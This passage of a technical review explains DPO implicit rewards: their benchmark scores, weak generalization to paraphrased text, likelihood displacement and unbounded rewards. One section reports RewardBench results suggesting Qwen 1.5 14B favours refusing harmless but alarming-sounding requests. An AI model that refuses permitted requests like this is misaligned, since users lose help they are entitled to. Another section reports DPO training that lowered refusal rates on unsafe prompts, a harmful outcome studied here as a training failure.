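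Even that comparison may be unfair to Tülu 3 DPO. Zhou and Li sum the log-ratio over all the tokens in a response, but Ai2 trained this model with length-normalized DPO, the default in its training documentation. The mismatch could matter because the responses written to be verbose average about 1,117 tokens and the terse ones about 528. Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length and scoring the model again would settle the question. The mismatch is unlikely to fully explain the low score, though, because Zephyr, which was trained with ordinary DPO, scored slightly lower.

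A model that always ranked the four responses in the same order, whatever the prompt, would get exactly 50 per cent of pairs right, because each pair appears with both possible answers. It would choose the best of the four responses 25 per cent of the time, because its top-ranked response suits exactly one of the four prompts. Its rankings would also be perfectly stable across paraphrases. The two DPO models' rankings were identical for all three wordings of a prompt 56 and 59 per cent of the time, about the same as Skywork's 58 per cent. Their low accuracy therefore seems to reflect fairly steady preferences among the responses that depend too little on what the user asked for, rather than simple instability.

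The likelihood score in the table suggests one possible reason. For Qwen 2.5, Zhou and Li summed the log-probabilities of a response's tokens but gave each token 7 per cent less weight than the one before, so the first ten tokens carry about half the total weight. This score beat both implicit rewards by about 6 points. A chat model usually assigns high probability to suitable openings for a reply. A DPO model's reference already does much the same, so the log-ratio subtracts much of that signal. This explanation is tentative because the models and the weighting differ, but it fits the Reasoning results on RewardBench, where removing the reference also helped.

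The RM-Bench and RMGAP results may be compatible, because an implicit reward could be relatively good at the first benchmark's task and poor at the second's. In RM-Bench, the better response is correct and the other contains an error or handles a safety request badly, whatever the style. In RMGAP, all four responses are acceptable and only their fit to the request matters. Controlled comparisons address the more general question of how well the two kinds of reward work on unfamiliar text.

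*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, evaluated more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. Most items have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Its table of the top 21 models also includes no DPO model scored by its implicit reward. The models listed are explicit reward models and general language models acting as judges, with scores from 72.5 to 84.1. Gopalan and colleagues tested DPO on this benchmark's data, but they measured likelihood accuracy, so their figures don't show how well DPO's implicit reward scores.

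### When "DPO reward" means plain likelihood

When the reference model is unavailable, Liu, Yao and colleagues set its probability to 1 for every response, as do Zang, Wei and colleagues in *Reward Auditor* (2026, first released in December 2025). The logarithm of 1 is zero, so only the policy's likelihood remains, as in the likelihood-only training objective. Here, however, the evaluator applies that score to a model trained with a reference.

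Two entries labelled "DPO" can therefore measure different things, depending on whether the score used the reference model. Leaving it out lowered scores by up to 18 points on RewardBench and up to 14 on RM-Bench, more than the 7.4 points separating the top 20 models there. A reader who doesn't know which score an evaluator used can't tell whether a low result reflects a poor implicit reward or the lack of a reference model.

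*Reward Auditor* measures a reward model's confidence as well as whether it ranks the better response higher. Zang and colleagues compute σ(r_w − r_l), the probability of preferring the better response under the Bradley-Terry model. They then test whether this confidence falls when they alter the prompts or responses in ten ways, such as adding typing errors, lengthening the text or translating it. Unlike accuracy, the confidence depends on β. If two responses have log-ratios 20 apart, it is 88 per cent with β at 0.1 and almost 100 per cent with β at 1. Using the raw likelihood instead of the log-ratio also changes the gap, and often makes it much larger.

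Their audit of 26 reward models on RM-Bench's chat data included two DPO models. Tülu 2 13B lost no significant confidence under any of the ten changes. SOLAR was unaffected by the five changes to prompts but lost confidence significantly under all five changes to responses. Its largest loss came when the researchers expanded responses and added Markdown. Its confidence then fell by an average of 0.9 times the standard deviation of the confidence changes across pairs, a large effect.

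SOLAR's results on RM-Bench also suggested a preference for plainer responses. Its implicit reward may really favour them, but ranking responses by total likelihood would also favour short, plain text. Readers can't attribute the pattern to SOLAR's preference training without knowing that the evaluators used the correct reference model.

### Benchmark scores as evidence about the policy

A high score with the correct reference model is good evidence that training moved the policy in the right direction on the kinds of pairs tested. Because the benchmark's prompts and responses mostly come from outside the training data, the score also suggests that the policy learned something more general than the labels on its training pairs. The policy and reference model together may be useful for choosing among candidate responses, as in the experiments where a DPO model selected its own training pairs.

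Lambert and colleagues suggest that RewardBench can serve as a quick check of a model's safety behaviour, especially for DPO models, which need no further reinforcement learning before use. In the Safety results, Qwen 1.5 14B ranked the refusal higher for 93 per cent of one set of dangerous requests, but ranked the helpful reply higher for only 41.6 per cent of harmless requests that sound alarming. They infer that it is likely to refuse too often. Zephyr Gemma showed the opposite pattern, ranking the refusal higher for 25 per cent of the dangerous requests and the helpful reply higher for 92.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

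These figures could help an evaluator decide what to test next, but they don't measure how often either model refuses. They show which response training favoured relative to the reference model. When Lambert and colleagues removed the reference model from the calculation, Qwen 14B's Safety score fell by 30.6 points, so its likelihoods must order many of the same pairs differently. Even the likelihoods cover only one wording of each refusal. The Safety section has only a few hundred prompts, so an evaluator can have the model answer them and count the refusals.

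Two studies examined whether benchmark scores predict the behaviour of trained policies, but neither compared a DPO model's implicit reward with that same model's output. Liu, Yao and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning against explicit reward models, then compared the reward models' benchmark scores with the policies' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.21 for RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that a high-scoring reward model could produce a much worse policy if the two came from different model families.

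A low score is also weak evidence against a policy, because training can weaken the reference model's preference for a correct response without reversing it. Nous Hermes may be an example, since its Reasoning score rose by 13.7 points when the evaluators used only the policy's probabilities.

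## How implicit rewards judge new wording and new subjects

In most benchmark comparisons between DPO models and explicit reward models, the base models and training data also differ. To isolate the effect of the reward formula, researchers have to train both kinds of reward model from the same language model, on the same preference pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The main remaining difference is then how each model computes its score.

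### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison with three instruction-tuned models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained each on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena (human votes on pairs of chatbot answers), and measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. They tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data separately for each kind of reward. DPO was trained for two passes and the explicit models for one.

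| Base model | Training data | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
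| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On pairs from the training dataset, the average difference in accuracy between the two kinds of reward was less than 0.1 points. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in all nine rows, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. Lin and colleagues report that across all five of their settings, including two not in the table, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 per cent lower on average and 7 per cent lower at most.

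With Gemma 2B, the implicit reward beat the explicit reward in 4 of 15 tests on other datasets, despite its lower averages, though never by more than 1.3 points. Two of those wins came from training on Arena and testing on UltraFeedback and Nectar, which, like Arena, consist largely of chat. The Arena-trained implicit reward also beat the explicit one on RewardBench, by 60.1 to 56.3. The implicit reward's three largest losses in the 15 tests were about 5 points each. Two came from training on HH-RLHF and testing on Nectar and Arena, and one from training on UltraFeedback and testing on WebGPT, a set of answers to questions from Reddit.

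The two remaining settings try to change only the responses or only the prompts. To test new responses, the researchers kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated answers with two versions of Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 label the pairs. To test new prompts, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles, though this changed the responses too, since new articles have new summaries. The explicit model was more accurate in both settings.

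The difference carried over to further training. Lin and colleagues had a DPO-trained Gemma 2B write eight answers to each prompt, used either the explicit or the implicit reward to pick the best and worst, and trained the model on those pairs. After two rounds, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward but only to 11.1 per cent with the implicit one. Chen, Liu and colleagues got larger gains from implicit rewards, but they also corrected for length and used some of the original preference data.

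### How one training step changes other rewards

These datasets differ in wording, subject and source at once, so we can't tell from the results which change hurts the implicit reward. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead derived mathematically how one training update on a preference pair changes the reward of another response.

When a language model reads a text, it computes a list of numbers called a hidden representation, which captures much of the text's meaning. To predict the next token, the model compares this representation with a table, the unembedding matrix, that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. An explicit reward model replaces the table with a single row, u, and applies it once, at the end of the response:

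r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the hidden representation of the prompt and response together, and the dot is an inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point the same way. Razin and colleagues assume that training changes only u, or only the unembedding matrix in the implicit case, and leaves the hidden representations fixed. One update on the pair (y_w, y_l) then changes the explicit reward of another response, y′, by

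ηg × h(y′) · [h(y_w) − h(y_l)]

where η is the learning rate and g is the fading weight σ(−margin). The reward of y′ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's. The words themselves don't appear in the formula. If "yes" and "sure" have similar representations after the same question, raising the reward of one raises the reward of the other.

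The implicit reward adds up log-probabilities over every token, so its formula compares every position in y′ with every position in the training responses. For a token s in y′ and a token t in the preferred response, the contribution to the change is

ηgβ² × ρ × (h · h′)

where h and h′ are the representations of the text before each token. The factor ρ depends on the tokens:

ρ = [1 if s = t, otherwise 0] − q(s) − p(t) + Σ_v p(v) q(v)

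Here p is the policy's distribution over the next token at that point in y′, and q is its distribution at that point in the training response. When the learning rate is small, the total change is close to the sum of these contributions minus the same sum for the rejected response.

Suppose the two contexts are alike, so h · h′ is large and positive, and in both the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and a third word 0.1. If both tokens are "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42, or 0.42, and training on one response raises the reward of the other. If the preferred response has "yes" where y′ has "sure", ρ is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42, or −0.48, and the update lowers the reward of "sure". Raising the reward of one synonym can lower that of another because the probabilities at any one position must add up to 1. For a rejected response the sign flips, so lowering the probability of "no"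 can raise the reward of "never".

If neither word would fit in the other's place, the terms in ρ are close to zero and the update has little effect. An implicit reward can therefore fail to carry over to unrelated text, but the formula predicts harm mainly for close paraphrases.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied a similar analysis to the policy's probabilities. They tracked various responses resembling the preferred or rejected one during DPO, and none became more likely. They argue that lowering the probability of an already unlikely response shifts probability towards whatever was already most likely and away from nearly everything else. This alone doesn't determine how the implicit rewards rank the responses, which depends on whose probabilities fall most.

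### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified case. Their Theorem 2 assumes that

- the hidden representations stay fixed during training;
- every response in the training data is a single token;
- both kinds of reward model are able to rank every training pair correctly.

The learning rate must also be below a stated limit. The test responses are single tokens too, and none of them appears as a response in the training data.

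Under these conditions, gradient descent brings both models to perfect accuracy on the training pairs. On the test pairs, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50 per cent throughout training, however well the hidden representations capture meaning. The explicit reward can do much better. Let u be the row that separates the preferred from the rejected training responses by the widest margin. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks at least every test pair that u ranks correctly.

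The implicit reward fails because, for a given prompt, it is equal for any two tokens that never occurred as responses in training. Two single-token responses to the same prompt share the sum that turns scores into probabilities, so that sum cancels from their reward margin. The margin then depends only on the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix, and training updates only the rows of tokens that occur as responses. Two unseen tokens keep their original rows, so their odds against each other stay the same as in the reference model. Razin and colleagues count the resulting tie as half correct.

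Real responses contain hundreds of tokens, nearly all of which also occur in the training data, so the theorem doesn't predict 50 per cent accuracy in practice. It does show that good hidden representations alone are not enough to make an implicit reward generalize.

### Agreeing in different words

To test the prediction about paraphrases, Razin and colleagues used 120 prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. The preferred reply always agreed, in one of four fixed wordings such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected reply always disagreed, in wordings such as "My judgement: never". They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models, with three random seeds each. This time they trained every parameter, including those that produce the hidden representations.

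Implicit and explicit rewards both ranked the original replies perfectly on the training and test prompts. The researchers then replaced the replies with paraphrases, such as "My response would be absolutely" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The explicit models still scored 100 per cent. The implicit rewards scored 2.2 per cent on the training prompts and 1.9 per cent on the test prompts, so they ranked the disagreeing reply higher almost every time. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

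A score near zero is much worse than the ties in the theorem, and it fits the prediction that training can push a paraphrase the wrong way. The exact figure may depend partly on the choice of phrases. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My". So do two of the four rejected replies in the training data, but none of the preferred ones. Training that made "My" a less likely opening would by itself lower the reward of the agreeing paraphrases. Razin and colleagues describe this kind of superficial cue, but paraphrases with other openings might have scored closer to 50 per cent.

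The information needed to rank the paraphrases was available before any reward training. At that point, the widest-margin row computed from the original replies ranked every paraphrased pair correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97 per cent in the others.

### Ordinary preference data

Razin and colleagues then trained six larger models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on realistic data. They used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. Each test set had 200 pairs. They used GPT-4.1 to make three more versions of the UltraFeedback test set, one with the responses reworded to overlap as little as possible with the originals, one with them translated into French, and one with them translated into Spanish. They checked 40 of the reworded responses by hand, and 39 had kept their meaning.

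| Test set | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Trained on UltraFeedback: implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Trained on RewardMATH: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
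| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models were more accurate than the implicit rewards on new pairs from the same source (75.2 per cent to 64.6) and on reworded and translated responses (an average of 66.5 per cent to 60.2). The implicit rewards were more accurate on mathematics and code (72.0 per cent to 62.1). Both kinds were more than 99 per cent accurate on the training pairs.

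The UltraFeedback results support the claim about wording less clearly than the averages suggest. Rewording lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones, and translation reduced the explicit models' accuracy far more. The implicit rewards were less accurate on reworded text mainly because they were already less accurate on the original. Razin and colleagues reply that a new UltraFeedback response is itself a change of wording, since it resembles the training responses in meaning but not in its exact tokens. That is plausible, but then the test sets don't cleanly separate familiar from unfamiliar wording.

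The results are much clearer for the models trained on RewardMATH. Both kinds of reward scored 97 per cent on new pairs from RewardMATH. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which Razin and colleagues treat as the same subject in different wording, the explicit models scored 98.8 per cent and the implicit ones 51.5 per cent, which is about chance. Implicit rewards trained on general chat had scored 73.7 per cent on those same pairs, so they did worse after training on 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions than after training on general chat.

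### Amount of training data

The gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback's own test pairs is surprising because Lin and colleagues found a gap of at most 2.7 points on the same dataset. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about 50 times as many as the study with the larger gap. With more pairs, a new response is more likely to share phrasing with the training data, and an implicit reward that depends on exact tokens should benefit most. Shi, Zhou and colleagues' theoretical result is consistent with this explanation, since DPO needs more examples than a separate reward model in their constructed task. No one seems to have tested the explanation by training both kinds of reward on increasing amounts of the same data.

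### Translated responses

The implicit rewards did better on the French and Spanish versions (61.6 and 61.2 per cent) than on the English paraphrases (57.9), even though a French response has very few tokens in common with an English one. Unfamiliar tokens therefore do not seem to be the whole problem. Translations may do better because, under the formula for ρ, an English synonym competes with the trained word for the same position, while a French word in the middle of a French sentence barely competes with English words. Length and layout also survive translation, so some of what training favoured may carry over.

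Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, found that the language of the prompt matters too. They used the implicit reward of a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO in English, with a length penalty, to rank responses in other languages, and took GPT-4o's preferences as the labels.

| What the reward was computed on | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
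|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response in the same language | 71 | 56 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
| English prompt, response in its own language | 71 | 61 | 62 | 67 | 69 |
| English prompt, response translated into English | 71 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |

Writing the prompt in English and adding an instruction to answer in the other language raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points. Translating the responses into English as well brought accuracy below chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorted the responses. Translated English may also differ from the English the model was trained on, in which case familiar vocabulary wasn't enough for the implicit reward to judge the responses accurately.

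The samples are small, with 100 pairs per language. The pairs also came from the highest and lowest scores under the second method in the table, which may have favoured that method.

### New subjects

The implicit reward's advantage on new subjects comes from two of the seven test sets. After training on UltraFeedback, it led on RewardBench's mathematics pairs in 14 of 18 runs. On the code pairs, it led in 13 of 18 and tied in the other five runs. The two kinds of reward did equally well on RewardMATH. After training on RewardMATH, neither reward did better than chance on any version of UltraFeedback, and the implicit reward led only on code.

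Code is the only subject where the implicit reward outperformed the explicit reward model after both kinds of training. Many of RewardBench's code pairs differ in only a token or two, so an explicit model has to detect a small difference in a single representation at the end of the program. An implicit reward adds up changes token by token, so the shared text before the bug cancels exactly and the faulty token contributes directly. This may explain the result, but Razin and colleagues leave the cause open.

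Other controlled comparisons are divided. Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma 2B on RewardBench's Reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83.0 and the implicit reward 71.7, the opposite of what Razin and colleagues found. After training on Arena, the implicit reward led by 73.6 to 62.0. The RM-Bench comparison on matched training data also favoured implicit rewards. Whether an implicit reward does better on a new subject seems to depend on the training data, the base model and the kind of error in the rejected response, so a developer would have to measure it in each case.

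### Other explanations for the gap

The two kinds of reward differ in ways besides their sensitivity to exact tokens, and Razin and colleagues tested two of these with Llama 3.1 8B.

An explicit reward model normally uses only the representation at the end of the response, when the whole text is available. An implicit reward also depends on representations from the middle, which may be misleading because the text is incomplete. To test this, the researchers trained an explicit model on the average of all the representations in a response. It behaved much like the ordinary explicit model, so using the intermediate representations doesn't account for the gap between implicit and explicit rewards.

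An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. When the researchers trained a version on the policy's log-probability alone, it too was less accurate than the explicit models on reworded text and as good or better on new subjects. Removing the reference model during training therefore doesn't make the reward less sensitive to wording. (They also reject a third explanation, that implicit rewards suffer from having to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them.)

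In another experiment, they trained language models that were given a prompt and response and asked whether the response was correct. The reward was the probability of the word "Yes". It is computed with the same unembedding matrix as an implicit reward, but "Yes" is a verdict on the response, not part of it. This reward behaved like an explicit reward. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 71.4 per cent on the original test pairs, 66.6 on reworded and translated ones, and 61.6 on new subjects. After training on RewardMATH, it scored 91.8 per cent on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the implicit reward had been at chance. The implicit reward's weakness therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens.

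Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, think the training target is also at fault. The usual method for rewarding individual steps of a solution trains a log-ratio on whole solutions, labelled only as right or wrong, and then splits it into a score for each step. Many different splits add up to the same total, so training hardly constrains the step scores, which may reflect formatting instead of sound reasoning. Gao and colleagues kept the log-ratio but divided it by length and trained it at every point in the solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct.

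With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their method scored 39.1 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, while an ordinary DPO reward scored 27.8. The gap was smaller on choosing the best of several complete solutions, where both methods score the whole text: 28.1 per cent against 25.1. A different training target can therefore make a log-ratio more useful for judging steps, but these tests don't show whether it would also fix the errors on paraphrases. DPO's low score on ProcessBench could come from the different format of the solutions or from the change of task from ranking complete answers to locating errors.

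### A poor judgement can be an accurate record

Unlike an explicit reward model's score, an implicit reward that ranks a paraphrase wrongly is still an accurate record of training, because it is computed exactly from the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. In the agree/disagree experiment, the higher reward for "I lean toward nope" means that training raised its probability relative to that of "My response would be absolutely". The ties in the theorem are also accurate, since training left the odds between the two unseen tokens unchanged.

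But the record covers exact wordings, and training can change the probability of a wording and of its meaning in opposite directions. Suppose a model can answer a question in only three ways:

| Answer | Probability before training | Probability after training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| "Sure" | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 |
| "No" | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.29 |

The implicit reward ranks "no" above "sure", which is wrong if people prefer agreement. The ranking correctly reflects that "sure" lost a larger share of its probability than "no" did, but the model now agrees 70 per cent of the time, up from 60. Adding the probabilities of the two agreeing answers before taking the ratio gives agreement a log-ratio of 0.15, compared with −0.29 for "no". This sum is easy to compute with only three possible answers, but a real model can express the same meaning in far more ways than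 anyone could list.

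## Whether a model writes the responses its implicit reward favours

All the accuracies so far describe responses that someone supplied, but people who use a language model see only the responses it writes. Two short results about averages connect the implicit reward to those responses.

### The average reward of a model's own responses

Suppose an evaluator samples many responses from the policy, computes the implicit reward of each and takes the mean. By the definition of KL divergence,

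mean over the policy's responses = β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

If the responses come from the reference model instead,

mean over the reference model's responses = −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Because a KL divergence is above zero unless the two models are identical, a trained model's own responses have a positive implicit reward on average, and the original model's responses have a negative one. (This follows from the fact that log z is at most z − 1. The average of π / π_ref over the reference model's responses is the sum of π over all responses, which is 1, so the average of log(π / π_ref) is at most zero.)

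The first result holds regardless of how good the responses are. The table below uses the earlier toy case, with three responses and β = 1, and adds a second policy trained on the same preferences with every label reversed.

| True reward | Probability before training | After accurate labels | Implicit reward | After reversed labels | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
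| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.17 | −0.55 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.04 | −1.55 |

Training on accurate labels raises the average true reward from 0.70 to 1.35, and the trained policy's responses have a mean implicit reward of 0.32. Training on reversed labels lowers the average true reward from 0.70 to 0.26, yet the mean implicit reward of that policy's responses is still positive, at 0.19. A positive mean therefore shows only that training changed the model.

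Responses with very low implicit rewards must also be rare in a model's output. If training made every response in a set at least k times less probable, the set can make up at most 1/k of the output. With β at 0.1, an implicit reward below −0.5 means the response became at least 148 times less probable, so all such responses together make up less than 0.7 per cent of the output.

A high implicit reward does not guarantee that the model will write the response. A response whose probability rises from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰ has an implicit reward of 2.3, but it is still so unlikely that the model will never write it in practice.

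### Why preferred responses can become less likely

The second average helps explain why the preferred responses in the training data often become less likely during DPO training. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO begins. Those responses then resemble the reference model's own samples, whose mean implicit reward starts at zero and has to fall as the policy changes.

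One experiment used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, with and without fine-tuning it first. With the earlier fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell during DPO, while the margin between them grew. Without it, the rewards of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

By this argument, a fall is likely but not certain. The average covers every response the reference model might write, whereas the training data contain only a few per prompt. A policy could therefore make every preferred response in the data more likely by taking probability from similar responses outside the data.

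The loss doesn't prevent the fall, because it depends only on the margin. The running example's margin of 1.5, for instance, could also arise like this:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −120 | −100 | −20 |
| Policy after training | −125 | −120 | −5 |
| Implicit reward | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |

The loss is 0.201 in both cases, but here the preferred response has become 148 times less probable. Both responses have lost probability to other responses, about which the pair contains no information.

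### Where the probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. It calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

In a very simple experiment, each model was trained with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred and rejected replies were one token each. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

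| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
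| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

When the two replies had opposite meanings, the probability moved to other spellings of the preferred one, such as "yes" with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of the probability could move to the opposite answer. Models that hadn't first been fine-tuned on the preferred responses behaved similarly, so this fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

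The explanation lies in the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. An update that favours "no" over "never" moves the model's hidden representation in the direction of the first row minus the second. Suppose the two rows differ in only one component, which measures how affirmative a word is: −1 for "no" and −2 for "never". The difference is +1, so the update makes the representation more affirmative. If the same component is 1 for "yes", a single large step could have this effect:

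| Reply | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 0.85 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| "Yes" (not in the pair) | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

The implicit reward ranks the training pair correctly. It also ranks "yes" above both responses, which reflects where the probability went, but an evaluator would see this only if they thought to score "yes".

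For longer responses, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden representations of the preferred and rejected responses. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score into groups of 512 and trained models on each group. The preferred responses' log-probability fell further in groups where the two responses in each pair were more similar, and rose in the least similar group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the fall.

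Displacement can undo safety training. In another experiment, Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal always ranked above a non-refusal, and a separate reward model ranked two responses of the same type. The models already refused most of the prompts, so both responses were refusals in more than 70 per cent of cases.

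DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so the falls weren't a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

For Llama, non-refusals as a group rose from 25.6 to 66.6 per cent of responses, a log-ratio of 0.96, while refusals had a log-ratio of −0.80. Computing a reward for each group would have revealed the problem. Reward accuracy on the training pairs would mostly have missed it, because most of those pairs compare two refusals.

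Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response's likelihood also prevented the fall, but raised the refusal rate less.

*3D-Properties* (2024) describes a similar pattern: the likelihood of rejected responses drops sharply, and probability spreads to responses outside the training data. It also reports that DPO works better on responses the policy wrote itself than on responses from other sources. The refusal experiment shows that training on the policy's own responses isn't enough to prevent the problem, because the model being trained had written both responses in every pair.

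### Rewards that grow without limit

When each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can adjust each response's probability separately. The loss then approaches its lowest possible value as the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero, as long as every preferred response keeps some probability above zero, however small. Nearly all of the probability can therefore go to responses that never appear in the data.

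For example, suppose the reference model gives both responses in a pair a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and training lowers the preferred one to 10⁻³⁰ and the rejected one to 10⁻⁶⁰. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are −2.3 and −9.2. The margin is 6.9 and the loss is only 0.001, although training has made the preferred response ten billion times less likely. A larger β slows movement towards such solutions but doesn't rule them out.

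Fisch and colleagues also analyse a toy policy that ignores word order and gives each word a fixed probability. If the preferred response is "the cat sat down" and the rejected one is "the cat sat up", DPO keeps raising the score of "down", which appears only in the preferred response, until eventually the policy writes "down down down down" almost every time. This gets worse as the two responses share more words.

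These results describe what the loss allows rather than what usually happens, because developers stop training early and a language model can't adjust the probability of each response separately. As a remedy, Fisch and colleagues trained the policy so that the differences between its implicit rewards matched those of an explicit reward model, which are always finite. On Reddit summaries, versions of this method did about as well as DPO when the preference data was unbiased, and significantly better when the data misleadingly linked length to preference. Their proof that the method finds the best policy requires data covering all possible responses. With only a small set of pairs, both responses in a pair could still become less likely together even if the reward differences matched.

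### Recognizing correct answers without writing any

The sharpest contrast between reward and output comes from *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, in which Razin, Lin and colleagues also tested implicit rewards on paraphrases. For this contrast, they used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. A proposed route is easy to check by confirming that each step follows an existing link, but no known method finds such routes efficiently in every network.

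Each prompt described a network with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. Both responses listed all the network's points in some order, but only the preferred one formed such a cycle. The researchers trained an implicit and an explicit reward model from Pythia 1B, with three random seeds. On test pairs, the implicit reward was higher for the preferred response 99.3 per cent of the time, and the explicit reward 98.0 per cent. When the researchers had the model behind the implicit reward generate its own responses, none was correct, even for the networks in its training data.

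Their Theorem 1 shows why this is possible. It concerns an implicit reward that gives every correct response a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one, and so ranks every such pair correctly. The policy behind it may still satisfy

π(correct) ≤ π_ref(correct) × e^(δ/β)

where π(correct) is the total probability of all correct responses. The proof constructs a suitable policy. One way is to multiply the reference model's probability of each correct response by e^(δ/β), leave the incorrect ones alone, and rescale everything to sum to 1. Every correct response then has a reward exactly δ above every incorrect one. The rescaling can only lower probabilities, so the total for correct responses rises by no more than the factor in the formula.

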